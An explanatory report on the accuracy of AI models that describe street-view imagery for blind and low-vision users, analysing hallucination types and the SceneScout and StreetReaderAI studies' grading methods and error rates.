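# How reliably AI models describe street scenes, and why plausible errors go unnoticed

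## How a model turns a street photograph into a description

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption, answer a question or read a sign. The large general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do this, and one use is describing streets to people who cannot see them.

The photographs are street-level panoramas that camera cars take every few metres along a road and that people can browse in Google Street View or Apple Look Around. Google's collection has more than 220 billion images from over 100 countries. A screen reader, which reads the contents of a display aloud, cannot describe a panorama, so blind people had no practical access to these images. *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google prototype that uses a vision-language model to turn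 the panorama into text that a screen reader can speak.

Most people who read these descriptions are blind or have low vision, and many read them at home before a trip. They want to know where a shop's entrance is or how a crossing works. Readers with a little sight may be able to enlarge the picture to check a detail, while those with none can compare the text with what they already know of the place, ask a sighted person, or go there. Before travelling to an unfamiliar street, they can only ask a sighted person, and the tool is much less useful if they have to do that for every sentence.

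Suppose a blind woman is planning a walk over a downtown crossing she has never used. The model writes that she is facing a four-way intersection with marked crosswalks, a pedestrian signal on the far corner, and a pharmacy on her left. The crosswalks are real, but the pole on the far corner carries only a traffic light for cars. This example is invented, but *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) reports the same mistake in a similar prototype built at Apple.

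### From panorama to text

The first step is to crop the image. A Street View panorama can measure 16,733 by 8,366 pixels, about 140 megapixels. StreetReaderAI cuts out the part that the user is virtually facing and sends it to the model as a square of 640 by 640 pixels, which shows objects in much less detail. A signal box 40 centimetres wide on a corner 20 metres away would be roughly 53 pixels wide in the panorama but only about six in the square, if the view spans 90 degrees.

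Next, the model turns the square into numbers. *Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) describes the standard design: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces tokens, which are lists of numbers representing what the patches contain. The projector converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words.

Commercial services also limit how much image detail reaches the model. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the rules for several of them in *Know When to Zoom*. Newer Claude models shrink any picture to at most 2,576 pixels on its long side and use patches 28 pixels square. OpenAI's default setting uses 32-pixel patches and rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 of them. A 640-pixel square is well within these limits, but the whole panorama is not. Sending the panorama would gain little anyway,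 because the signal box would be only about eight pixels wide after Claude shrank the image.

The language model receives text together with the image tokens. StreetReaderAI's prompt tells the model that it is an expert in describing scenes for blind people, lists what to concentrate on (such as key objects, spatial relationships and navigation cues), and asks for two or three sentences. The model also receives map data giving the nearest address, the direction of view, and nearby businesses with their distances and positions. The user can add a profile that mentions, say, a guide dog. A reader told of a pharmacy on her left therefore cannot tell whether its name came from the shop sign or from the map.

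Then the model writes, one token at a time, a token of text being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and everything it has written so far:

P(next token | image, prompt, text so far)

The model picks a word, adds it to the text and calculates again which words are likely to come next. No step requires a particular part of the image to support a particular word. After "a pedestrian", the word "signal" may be likely because of something on the far corner in the photograph, or because "signal" often follows "pedestrian" in sentences about downtown crossings. Once "signal" is in the text, later words have to fit it.

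### Where wrong details come in

Small things go first. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express an object's size in tokens:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks before it reaches the model, and t is the width of a patch. The signal box shrinks from 53 pixels to about six, so with 32-pixel patches S is roughly 0.2. On the paper's test images, the value of S at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, so the box is at or below the bottom of that range. Those targets were symbols on drawings and controlled images, whereas a street scene offers other clues, such as the pole. Still, the 12 models tested included GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so newer models still have the problem.

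Crowding also affects how much a model finds. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request without changing the scale, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 0.77 to 0.47. A model describing a busy junction also has to look for many things at once. Higher resolution can't reveal a signal hidden behind a parked lorry.

Vohra and Xu tested what models do when they cannot make out a detail. They gave several models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, always with the option of answering that the image was not detailed enough. They then looked at the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged tiles. Two Claude and two Gemini models abstained in about half of these cases. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of these cases, and the Claude models in 5 to 9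 per cent. Models seldom claimed to read random printed codes that were too small to make out. Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of this difference, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess and a random code does not. A street scene also allows many plausible guesses, and a prompt that asks only for a description does not offer the option of answering "cannot tell".

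Those guesses come from learned expectations, which researchers call language priors. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their influence on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, by comparing its next-word probabilities with and without the image. The two sets of probabilities were much closer when the model answered wrongly (a divergence of 0.46) than when it answered correctly (1.20), which means the image had little effect on the wrong answers. Given an image of Snow White with six dwarfs, the model answered "seven", as it did with no image.

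Ren and colleagues also argue that the encoder had registered the objects, since in 83 per cent of the failures the encoder alone judged correctly whether the object was present. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their published precision and recall imply that the object was in the picture in about 82 per cent of those failures. A detector that always answered "present" would have done nearly as well. Since most of the failures were false negatives, where the model denied an object that was there, the encoder test provides little evidence about invented objects.

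*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on the internal workings of five models. The experiments used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to find out which components change the answer. Suppressing the components linked to invented objects cut such errors by up to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is evidence that those components help cause the errors, but the experiments tested yes-or-no questions about single objects rather than free descriptions.

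Newer models are less swayed by expectations, and they can err in the opposite direction by denying objects that are present. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 124 artificial scenes, each with one out-of-place object present and one typical object erased. GPT-5.2 recognised the present objects 80.5 per cent of the time, and its "yes" answers were right 97.6 per cent of the time, so denial was its main fault. Gemini 3 Flash was more balanced, at 92.5 and 90.5 per cent. The test was harsh, because half of the questions about a present object opened with a statement that it was not there. In many of the open models, stronger wording produced more errors on the same image, which matters for street-view tools because they surround their images with text. Most models recognised many of the objects they had denied when the image was cropped closer to them.

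In the extreme case, models describe an image they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about pictures without supplying them. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described visual details, including car number plates, over 60 per cent of the time on average. The questions presupposed a picture, which encourages such answers. But the descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images, so a blind user whose upload failed might never find out that the model had no image.

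Models also tend to misread signs as the words their surroundings suggest. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 scenes in which a sign or label carried a misspelt word and the surroundings suggested the normal one. All 15 models sometimes returned the normal word, at rates from 8 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash) to 59 per cent (InternVL3-38B). Blurring the lettering raised GPT-5.5's rate from 19 to 40 per cent. Greying out everything except the sign lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 30 to 11 per cent, so the surroundings caused a good part of its errors. Real signs are rarely misspelt, so these are not error rates for ordinary streets. But unusual street and shop names are common, and *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) describes similarly plausible but visually wrong readings of text that forms no ordinary word.

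Errors about left and right have their own causes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) found that in models from the Qwen and InternVL families, 64 to 93 per cent of wrong left-right and up-down answers stayed the same when the two objects in the question were swapped. Such a model answers "left" both when asked where the pharmacy is relative to the bank and when asked where the bank is relative to the pharmacy. For the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93 per cent of the wrong left-right answers matched the answer it gave for a blank image, compared with 63 per cent of the correct ones, which suggests a simple bias towards "left".

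Words like "left" and "right" can be ambiguous. A bag can be to the left of a man from the camera's viewpoint but to his right from his own. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) uses this example and notes that training data rarely distinguish the two viewpoints. Zooming in to recover lost detail can make the problem worse, because *Visual Funnel* (2025) shows that an object's position within a crop can differ from its position in the full image.

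### Kinds of error, and which ones sound right

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement that the image does not support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether they concern an object, its attributes or its relations to other things. It also separates contradictions of the image from contradictions of general knowledge. A slightly different list is more useful for street scenes.

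| Kind of error | At the crossing | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A pedestrian signal that is not there | Yes, if such places usually have one |
| Wrong attribute | A brick shopfront becomes concrete | Often, since both are ordinary |
| Misread text | An unusual street name becomes a common one | Yes for a familiar word, no for a garbled one |
| Wrong position | The pharmacy is on the right, not the left | Nearly always |
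| False negative | "There is no bench at the bus stop", but there is | Nearly always |

A plausible error is a false statement that fits what a street scene usually contains. Readers would notice an invented elephant, but a sentence that swaps left for right still sounds ordinary, and only someone who knows the street could spot the mistake. False negatives, which say that something is absent when it is present, may be the hardest to catch because an absence rarely surprises anybody. Omissions are different, since a three-sentence description has to leave out most of the street, and not mentioning a bench doesn't deny that one is there.

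Whether a sentence counts as an error also depends on the ground truth, the record used to judge it. A description can perfectly match a two-year-old photograph and still mislead a visitor if the street has changed since.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Researchers call descriptions stable or consistent in two largely unrelated senses. The first concerns the street. Jain and colleagues asked whether the things mentioned in each sentence would probably still be there when someone visits, as buildings and kerbs would but parked cars would not. This report calls this lasting content.

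The other sense, repeat consistency, is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again about the same image. Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their printed codes a second time, and 84 to 100 per cent of the repeated readings agreed, depending on the model and setting. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, sample several answers, measure how similar each is to the original, and treat low average similarity as a hint that the model is making something up.

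Repeated answers can agree and still share a mistake, so only disagreement is conclusive, since it shows that at least some of them are wrong. For example, a model may lean towards "left" whatever the picture shows. The sentence about the pedestrian signal at the crossing could pass both tests. It describes lasting content, since signals stay up for years, and a model that associates downtown crossings with signals may well report one ten times out of ten.

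## SceneScout: grading street descriptions sentence by sentence

SceneScout is the Apple prototype that reported a pedestrian signal where there was none. Gaurav Jain, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, built it during an internship at Apple, and he and two Apple researchers released a preprint about it in April 2025. Jain and his colleagues had ten blind and low-vision people use the system, then graded a sample of its text sentence by sentence. SceneScout used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the percentages below are not the error rates of a current model.

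### From a planned walk to a table of descriptions

Route Preview, one of SceneScout's two modes, is for planning a particular walk. The user enters a start and a destination, and SceneScout divides the route into segments of 30 to 40 metres, so that neighbouring panoramas in Apple's street-level imagery don't overlap much. GPT-4o describes each segment. At intersections it receives the full 360-degree view, since traffic and signals can be on any side, and elsewhere it receives the 180 degrees ahead. The descriptions appear in a table with one row per segment, each in short, medium and long versions that average about one and a half, three and a half, and eight sentences. For the destination, SceneScout gives a fuller description of the entrance, the pavement, the words on nearby signs and the objects that someone with a cane might use as landmarks.

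Virtual Exploration has no fixed route. The user types in what she wants to find out, and the descriptions focus on that. In the paper's example, a fictional engineer called Maya is thinking of moving to Greenpoint in Brooklyn and wants a quiet residential area with parks and good amenities. At each intersection the model summarises what lies down every street and recommends one, but Maya can choose another.

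In both modes, Apple Maps supplies pictures and map data, including street names and nearby businesses with their distances. The model does not always combine the two well. In the paper's sample output for a walk north along Westlake Avenue, the short description of one intersection places the shop California Closets 59 metres north, which is straight ahead, but the long description places it 59 metres to the left. The model wrote both descriptions in a single response, from the same map data.

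The prompt may have encouraged some of the model's mistakes. For intersections, it requires the model to report whether there are audible pedestrian signals, which beep or speak to tell blind people when to cross, and tactile paving, the textured slabs that mark a crossing underfoot. It also instructs the model to be as specific as it can. The sample answer describes an intersection with tactile paving on all four sides and audible signals. The prompt doesn't give the model the option of answering that the photographs don't show whether these features are present.

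That demand is hard to meet from a still image, which has no sound. The best visual evidence for an audible signal is a small push-button unit on a pole, the kind of object models most easily miss. If a model has to give an answer, and its prompt includes a sample answer in which the signals are present, it may be more likely to write "audible signals" regardless of what is on the corner. Jain and colleagues did not test how much the prompt contributed, but one of their participants encountered this error.

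### Who graded the sentences, and against what

The study produced 40 usage logs, as each of the ten participants used two modes and covered two places in each. The researchers randomly sampled 20 per cent of the descriptions in these logs, which gave them 126 descriptions with over 550 sentences. The descriptions were of downtown areas in nine US cities, including New York, Chicago, Seattle and Sunnyvale.

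Two researchers graded a small subset together and settled their differences by discussion. One of them then graded all the rest, so most of the results depend on one person's judgement. The preprint does not report how often the two disagreed, so readers can't tell how much another person's grades would have differed.

The ground truth was the images, map data and user settings that the model had received. Nobody visited the streets. A sentence about a bus stop counted as correct if the stop was visible in the images or listed in the map data.

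| Grade | Share of sentences | An example from the grading form |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% | A bus stop that the images or the map data show |
| Partly correct | 14% | A bus stop that exists, but on the other side |
| Not correct | 8% | A bus stop that neither source shows |
| Cannot tell | 6% | The wording of a street sign that something partly hides |

Because of the rule about map data, the 72 per cent probably overstates how well GPT-4o reads images. When the model copies "68 metres north" from Apple Maps, it earns a correct grade without using the picture. Jain and colleagues found the map data generally more accurate than what the model drew from the imagery, so sentences that depended on the pictures alone may well have been correct less than 72 per cent of the time. They give no separate figure for those sentences.

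The 72 per cent figure is also subject to sampling error. If the 550 sentences were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. But sentences about the same street are not independent, and if each description counted as only one observation, the margin would be nearer eight points. Comparing the figure with StreetReaderAI's results requires even more caution, because Froehlich and colleagues graded answers to users' questions rather than individual sentences in descriptions. They found that 703 of 816 answers were correct.

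### What was wrong with the wrong sentences

Forty per cent of the errors were plausible visual details that were not in the image, like the pedestrian signal. Factual errors, such as misread text, made up 19 per cent. Another 16 per cent were spatial errors, such as "left" for "right", and 16 per cent were whole objects that the model invented, including a sign reading "Maintenance Yard".

These figures add up to 91 per cent. The other 9 per cent probably falls under the grading form's two remaining headings, one for "other" errors and one for plausible but inaccurate adjectives, such as calling graffiti a mural or a dark door an open one.

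Errors appeared in 22 per cent of sentences, counting the 14 per cent that were partly correct and the 8 per cent that were not correct. If 40 per cent of those errors were plausible additions, then about 9 per cent of all sentences, or roughly one in eleven, added something plausible that was not there. Plausible additions, factual errors and spatial errors together come to about 16 per cent of all sentences. This seems to be the source of the 16 per cent figure in the paper's introduction for errors that blind users may fail to detect.

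Even that figure may be too low, because it leaves out wholly invented objects. On the grading form, this category covered statements that nothing in the image or map data suggested. Such a statement looks absurd to a grader who can see the photograph, but a blind reader has only the text, and a "Maintenance Yard" sign is an ordinary thing to find on a city street. Including the invented objects raises the share to about 20 per cent of all sentences.

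The grading form had no heading for false negatives, although SceneScout's prompts encourage statements about what is absent. The intersection prompt requires the description to say whether signals are present, and the exploration mode produces sentences such as "No commercial buildings or transit stops in sight", which one of the prompts gives as a sample answer. Graders could still mark such a sentence wrong, but the published breakdown does not show how often they did. That figure would be useful because some newer models err mainly by denying objects that are present. Running SceneScout on one of them could change the mix of errors as well as the total.

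This method cannot detect omissions. If a description leaves out a flight of steps, there is no sentence about the steps to grade, and every sentence can still be correct.

Apple's *ACM Human-Computer Interaction Conference (CHI) 2026* (2026) lists a talk on SceneScout in Barcelona on 15 April, under a new title that replaces "Street View Imagery" with "Street Level Imagery" and drops "Agent". An unsigned online summary of the version that Jain and colleagues published at the conference gives the same main figures as the preprint: 40 logs, over 550 sentences, 72 per cent correct, 8 per cent incorrect and 95 per cent likely to stay the same over time. It also gives the same model, GPT-4o, and the same participant ratings for relevance and usefulness. The published version therefore appears to report the same experiment, with no new test of a later model.

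The only apparent change is in the types of error. The summary describes them as evenly split between hallucinations, factual errors, spatial errors and plausible additions, whereas the preprint's shares were 40, 19, 16 and 16 per cent, with plausible additions the largest. This may just be loose wording, since the summary gives no percentages for the types. If the split were even, plausible additions would make up about 5.5 per cent of all sentences instead of 9. In November 2026, Apple's research page for the paper by Jain and colleagues still had the 2025 title and abstract.

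### From one sentence to a whole description

The abstract says that most descriptions are accurate, with 72 per cent in brackets. But the researchers graded sentences, and nobody reads only one sentence. Suppose each sentence has a 22 per cent chance of containing an error, and that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a description of n sentences contains no error is then:

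P(no error) = (1 − 0.22)^n = 0.78^n

This gives 14 per cent for eight sentences, which is about the average length of a long description. The other columns show that the result depends a good deal on what counts as an error.

| Sentences | Free of any error | Free of fully wrong sentences | Every sentence confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 92% | 72% |
| 4 | 37% | 72% | 27% |
| 8 | 14% | 51% | 7% |

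In the last column, sentences the grader could not check count as failures, which is harsh. But even on the most generous count in the table, about half of the long descriptions would contain at least one wrong sentence.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. All the sentences in a description come from the same few images, and some streets are harder to describe than others. A lorry blocking the view or a wrong street name near the start can cause errors in several sentences. Errors can also pass from one description to the next, because each prompt includes earlier text (the last three descriptions, according to the summary of the conference version) and 31 per cent of graded sentences repeated something the user had already heard.

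All of this makes errors bunch together, so more than 14 per cent of the long descriptions were probably free of them. In the most extreme case, 78 per cent would be flawless and the other 22 per cent would have an error in every sentence. The true share is presumably between these two figures, but the preprint does not include a count of flawless descriptions among the 126, which would have settled it.

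If 22 per cent of sentences contain an error, a description of eight sentences has 1.8 faulty ones on average, whether or not the errors cluster. A five-minute walk of 400 metres has ten to thirteen segments, so someone who read only the short descriptions would read 15 to 20 sentences, and three or four would contain an error. The real number may be higher, because short descriptions in Route Preview had errors in a larger share of their sentences than longer ones did.

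Jain and colleagues put this down to how much each short sentence contains. The short description of the Westlake Avenue intersection begins with a sentence that makes five claims: the intersection is four-way, it has audible signals, it has tactile paving, the pavements are wide, and there is a public transport stop 68 metres north. One false claim makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If every sentence made five independent claims, an error rate of 22 per cent per sentence would mean only about 5 per cent per claim. Grading by sentence is therefore rather coarse, and it can make a dense description look worse than a padded one with just as many false claims. It also gives a mistaken colour the same weight as a missing signal, though the signal matters more to someone about to cross the road.

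### Does 95 per cent of it last?

SceneScout's other headline figure, given in the abstract, is that 95 per cent of the descriptions cover stable visual elements, even in older imagery. That figure combines the sentences graded "likely" to stay true with those graded "possibly". The grader judged 79 per cent of sentences likely to stay true, because they described buildings, streets, trees and the like. A further 16 per cent would only possibly stay true, usually because they described how busy a street was or mentioned something seasonal. The last 5 per cent were probably out of date already, since they described a particular vehicle, a person or a temporary event.

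SceneScout also didn't measure whether these things had lasted. The grader looked at the old photograph and judged whether its contents would probably remain. A return visit, or a comparison with a later panorama of the same place, would have shown what had changed. The form gave a Starbucks on the right as an example of something likely to last, which is usually a fair guess, though a coffee shop may have closed since the photograph was taken.

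The form also asked the grader to assume that the picture was at least a couple of months old. Street imagery is often much older. Jain and colleagues cite a 2013 study of about 1,000 Google Street View panoramas and a 2019 analysis of 74,000, both of which found an average age of two years. They give no figure for the Apple images that SceneScout uses. If those are about as old, a grader who had two months in mind would have underestimated how much the street had changed.

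There is decent evidence that the basic structure of a street changes slowly. The preprint cites five earlier studies that compared inspections of pedestrian infrastructure in street imagery with conventional methods such as visits, and it reports strong agreement between the two. An old photograph can therefore be a reasonable guide to kerbs and crossings. This evidence supports the "likely" grade for such features better than the grading itself does, but it does not help with shop names or roadworks.

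Lasting content can also be false, as the missing pedestrian signal shows. Somebody planning a walk needs sentences that are both correct and likely to remain so, and the preprint does not report how many passed both tests. If 72 per cent were correct and 79 per cent were likely to last, between 51 and 72 per cent were both. The figure would be about 57 per cent if the two properties were independent. The study also did not test whether GPT-4o would write the same sentence on a second attempt.

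SceneScout prompted the model to focus on lasting features, noting that the images were old and that any construction in them might already be finished. One participant still got a description of a construction zone on the right, with orange barriers that might affect accessibility. He said the work could have finished since then, and he had no way of knowing. Other users heard about FedEx trucks, which were also unlikely to still be there.

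Jain and colleagues suggest telling users when the camera car took the picture. This would be easy, and it would have helped with the construction zone, because readers can treat roadworks photographed last month differently from roadworks photographed three years ago. But the date applies to the whole picture, so readers still have to consider what kind of thing each sentence describes to judge whether it is likely to be out of date. A date also doesn't help when the model describes a signal that was not there on the day of the photograph. For such errors, the researchers propose that the description itself indicate uncertainty, for example by mentioning that leaves cover part of a sign. They did not build or test either idea.

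### What ten users noticed

All ten participants worked for a large US technology company and used screen readers. Nine were totally blind and one had low vision. Six were software engineers, so the group probably knew more than most blind people about how such models fail. During a video call of 90 to 120 minutes, each participant tried both modes, once in a place they knew (usually a neighbourhood where they had lived or worked) and once in an unfamiliar downtown area that the researchers picked at random.

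Participants found SceneScout useful, rating Route Preview 4.1 out of 5 and Virtual Exploration 4.2. A woman who knew Minneapolis was pleased that the text mentioned the skywalks between its buildings, which she had learnt about only by asking people when she moved there. The text also mentioned a sign restricting Nicollet Avenue to authorised vehicles, and she pointed out that nobody could catch an Uber there. Another participant learnt that an area he had only crossed by bus had decent pavements, and said he thought he could walk there. Descriptions can evidently change what people decide to do, so it matters whether they are right.

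Trust was lower, at 3.5 out of 5 in both modes. Ratings varied more for Route Preview (standard deviation 1.2) than for Virtual Exploration (0.7). Users whose trust is well calibrated trust correct statements more than false ones. We cannot tell whether these ten users did from a single rating of the whole system, even if 3.5 out of 5 seems about right for a system that scored 72 per cent.

One participant caught an error because he knew the local streets. A description stated that street signs identified the road as Figueroa Avenue. He first said he did not know whether this was true, then mentally went through the streets north of Mission Bay Boulevard and realised that Figueroa Avenue was not among them. (The preprint attributes the remark to the participant with low vision in one place and to a totally blind participant in another.) The grading form lists "Freeway" misread as "Figueroa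 Avenue" among its examples of factual errors, so the sign presumably said "Freeway" and the model replaced it with a more normal street name. Nothing in the description revealed the mistake, and he could not have checked the name this way in a city he did not know.

Another participant found that a description reported audible pedestrian signals at a crossing that had none, and said he would not trust the data at all if it was incorrect. This mistake is more serious than a wrong street name because a person who expects the sound may stand waiting for it. The participant with low vision already guards against such errors by trusting nothing until he has touched the signal himself. He can only do this at the kerb, so it doesn't help someone at home choose between two routes.

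Several participants judged the system by how well it described places they knew, a sensible test that can mislead. One was reassured by a correct account of the apartment buildings and ground-floor shops on Central Avenue and gave the system four out of five for trust, but added that the sample was too small. That concern is justified. If 22 per cent of sentences contain an error, and again assuming that errors are independent, a person who checks five sentences about a familiar street has a 29 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

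Some participants complained about statements that are hard to grade. One objected to "landscaped area", which could mean grass, dirt or a park. The participant with low vision wanted to know how the model could tell that a neighbourhood was quiet, and suspected that it was making this up. A photograph records no noise and only one moment of traffic, but a quarter of the graded sentences mixed objective description with judgements such as "quiet", "bustling" or "well-maintained". These sentences were much more common in Virtual Exploration, mainly where the model was trying to answer the user's request. In the sample output for Maya, who had asked for somewhere quiet, the model recommends Russell Street because its houses, parked cars and trees indicate "a quieter residential area". The model took the word from her request, and the picture offers little evidence for it.

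Position was a problem even where the text was not strictly wrong. One participant wanted to know the angle at which kerb ramps met the road, because some corners in his city have two ramps at 90 degrees and others have one at 45. Another pointed out that the camera had been in the middle of the road, whereas he would be on the pavement. For a person on the left-hand pavement, cars parked along the left kerb are on the right. A grader who works from the camera's position can pass a sentence that would confuse a pedestrian, so spatial descriptions may cause more trouble than their 16 per cent share of the errors suggests.

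The researchers could have estimated how many errors the ten participants missed by comparing the grader's marks with the recordings of what each person had questioned, since the graded sentences came from the participants' own sessions. The preprint contains no such comparison. The participants also did not walk any of the routes after reading about them, which is when they would have noticed many of the remaining errors. Jain's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Enabling Agency in Access to Visual Experiences for Blind Users*, names three conditions for acting independently: knowing the options, being able to choose between them, and getting clear feedback on the result. He credits SceneScout with the first two.

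## StreetReaderAI: grading answers to blind users' questions

Google's prototype StreetReaderAI describes streets, as SceneScout does, but also answers users' questions about them. In a lab study, eleven blind and low-vision people asked it 816 questions, and Froehlich and colleagues marked 86.3 per cent of the answers correct. That figure is for an early 2025 system using Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since released several newer Gemini models.

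### Status messages and chat

A user types a place or an address and arrives at the nearest panorama, facing her destination. The left and right arrow keys turn her by 45 degrees. The up arrow moves her to the next panorama, 5 to 15 metres ahead, and another key moves her to the next intersection or 70 metres along the road, whichever comes first.

After each turn or step, a synthetic male voice reads a status message. It gives the direction she is facing, the distance she has moved and the places nearby, as in "Starbucks Coffee is now on your left 12 meters away". The program assembles these messages from Google's map data, without using the vision-language model. She can press other keys to hear the address, the next intersection or the date of the photograph.

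The model responds only on request, because an early version that described every new view automatically gave people too much to listen to. One key produces a description of the current view. Another opens the chat, where the user can type or speak a question. The answer arrives in less than a second on average, and a female voice reads it aloud.

During a chat, the model receives a new 640-by-640-pixel picture and updated map data each time the user turns or takes a step. It keeps these for the session, up to about a million tokens, or more than 4,000 pictures. In Google's summary of the project, Froehlich and colleagues describe a user who passes a bus stop, turns a corner and asks where the stop was. The model answers that it is about 12 metres behind her. StreetReaderAI has no separate component for tracking positions, so the model has to work out the stop's location from the pictures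 and the text that came with them.

Each picture StreetReaderAI gives its model shows only one direction, at eye level, whereas SceneScout gave its model views in every direction at intersections. If a StreetReaderAI user asks about something she hasn't yet turned towards, the answer may not be in any picture the model has received.

### What people asked, and who marked the answers

The participants were aged 20 to over 66. All used white canes and screen readers, and none had used street-level imagery before. After a practice visit to a New York café, they investigated a bus stop, a playground and a Mexican restaurant. Ten then made a virtual walk to an ice cream shop in Minneapolis, and seven made another to a Japanese restaurant in Paris. The researchers chose places the participants didn't know so that they would have to rely on the tool. Six also had time to visit a place of their choice.

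Participants much preferred asking questions to requesting descriptions, sending 917 chat messages and making only 136 description requests. Froehlich and colleagues gave each message up to three labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Type of message | Share of 917 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial orientation | 27.0% | How far away is the bus stop? |
| Whether an object exists | 26.5% | Is there a bench at the park? |
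| Request for a description | 18.4% | What is in front of me? |
| Where something is | 14.9% | Where is the restaurant entrance? |
| Follow-up | 14.4% | Tell me more about the mural |
| Nearby places | 9.3% | Is there a train station close by? |

Another 5.6 per cent were about safety or accessibility, such as whether a route had stairs, and only 1.6 per cent asked the model to read a sign. The tasks shaped this mix, since people sent to a playground will ask about slides. The 101 messages not counted as questions were presumably mostly thanks and commands.

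During each session, the lead researcher noted when the model gave a wrong answer or declined to answer. The researchers later compared these notes with the logs and video recordings. An answer seems to have counted as correct unless somebody flagged it, so a small mistake in a quick spoken reply could have gone unnoticed. The paper reports no second, independent grader. It also doesn't report how accurate the 136 descriptions were, because the researchers graded only the chat answers.

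| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 86.3% |
| Partly correct | 26 | 3.2% |
| Wrong | 32 | 3.9% |
| Abstention | 54 | 6.6% |

The published total of 816 is probably one too high, because the four counts add up to 815, and 703 is 86.3 per cent of 815 but 86.2 per cent of 816.

The answers were far from independent, so the margin of error is wider than the 2.4 or so percentage points either way that independent answers would give. Participants sent an average of 57 chat messages each across four places (the café, the bus stop, the playground and the restaurant), or about 630 messages, over two-thirds of the total. The researchers also had a list of questions about each of these places, and participants who didn't know an answer could ask the model. Many of the 816 questions must therefore have been near-repeats about the same few scenes. The result is good evidence of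 how Gemini 2.0 Flash handled those scenes but much weaker evidence about streets in general. Froehlich and colleagues call for tests in other settings and outside the lab.

### Wrong denials

Twenty of the 32 wrong answers were false negatives, such as reporting no bike rack or park bench where there was one. Four were misidentifications, including a yellow speed bump mistaken for a crosswalk. Another four came when users asked whether something existed, such as outdoor seating at a restaurant, before the destination was fully in view. The rest included placing a Japanese restaurant on a corner when it was in the middle of the block, and advising a user to move closer to a destination when no nearer panorama existed.

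The model gave 20 false negatives in 816 answers. A user who hears "no" needs to know how often a "no" is wrong, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy. Participants sent 243 messages asking whether an object existed. Assuming all 20 false negatives were replies to these, a quarter of the model's "no" answers were wrong if it gave 80 of them, and an eighth if it gave 160. The paper does not report how many it gave, so the true rate is unknown, but it could easily be several times the 3.9 per cent error rate across all answers.

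StreetReaderAI missed the benches at the playground partly because they were in the distance and so appeared small in the picture. The form of the question probably matters too. "Is there a bench?" calls for a yes or no, while a description can leave the bench out. SceneScout mostly wrote descriptions, and its largest group of errors was plausible additions. The difference between the two systems' errors may therefore have as much to do with what people asked for as with the models.

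Gemini abstained 54 times, at most 14 of them because of what it could or couldn't see in the image. In 25 cases it lacked geographic information, usually about places more than 50 metres away, and in 15 it would have needed something like a bus timetable or a menu. The remaining 14 include requests that no picture could settle, such as planning a visit to the playground. Abstaining when it can't make out an object, such as a bench, should in principle prevent false negatives, but Gemini wrongly denied that something was there 20 times. Connecting the model to timetables and a wider map, as Froehlich and colleagues suggest, would deal with most of the abstentions but not the false negatives.

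### The bike rack

One false negative recurred in the restaurant task, where participants imagined meeting a friend who wanted to know whether to drive or cycle. There was a bike rack outside, but it was not prominent in the image. Several participants got the answer that there was no rack, while in other sessions the model identified it correctly.

When the researchers asked at the end of the task whether there was a bike rack, seven of the eleven participants (63.6 per cent) answered correctly, the worst result among 20 questions about the three places. Everyone got 15 of the questions right, including whether the bus stop had a shelter and whether the playground had swings. The other four questions, which some participants got wrong, were about the benches, the ground under the climbing frame, the look of the restaurant building and its parking. Errors were concentrated in a few details,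 so a person who asked only about large, obvious things could have had a session with no mistakes.

Froehlich and colleagues attribute every wrong answer in this test to the model rather than to participants misunderstanding it. (Three of the 220 answers were non-responses, and the researchers don't say which, so perhaps not all four of the others said there was no rack.) A restaurant without a bike rack is normal, so participants had no reason to question what they heard. The mistake could also survive a real visit. A visitor would notice if a rack she expected was missing, but if she believes there is none, she tells her friend to drive and never looks for it.

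The model was inconsistent as well as wrong, but this was not a strict test of repeat consistency, which requires the same image. Participants could turn, step forward and phrase the question as they liked, and each had a different chat history. A slightly different angle might have made the rack easier to see. This hardly matters to users, since two people who ask the same question about the same restaurant can get opposite answers. Each participant heard only their own session, so it took a researcher who had watched all eleven to notice the disagreement.

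Some people tried to check an answer by asking again. About 6 per cent of the messages were clarifications or confirmations, and in one of the paper's examples a user asks the model "to confirm" that there is no bike rack along the sidewalk. A second "no" in the same chat is weak evidence, because the model's input includes its first answer and the wording of the question suggests the same reply.

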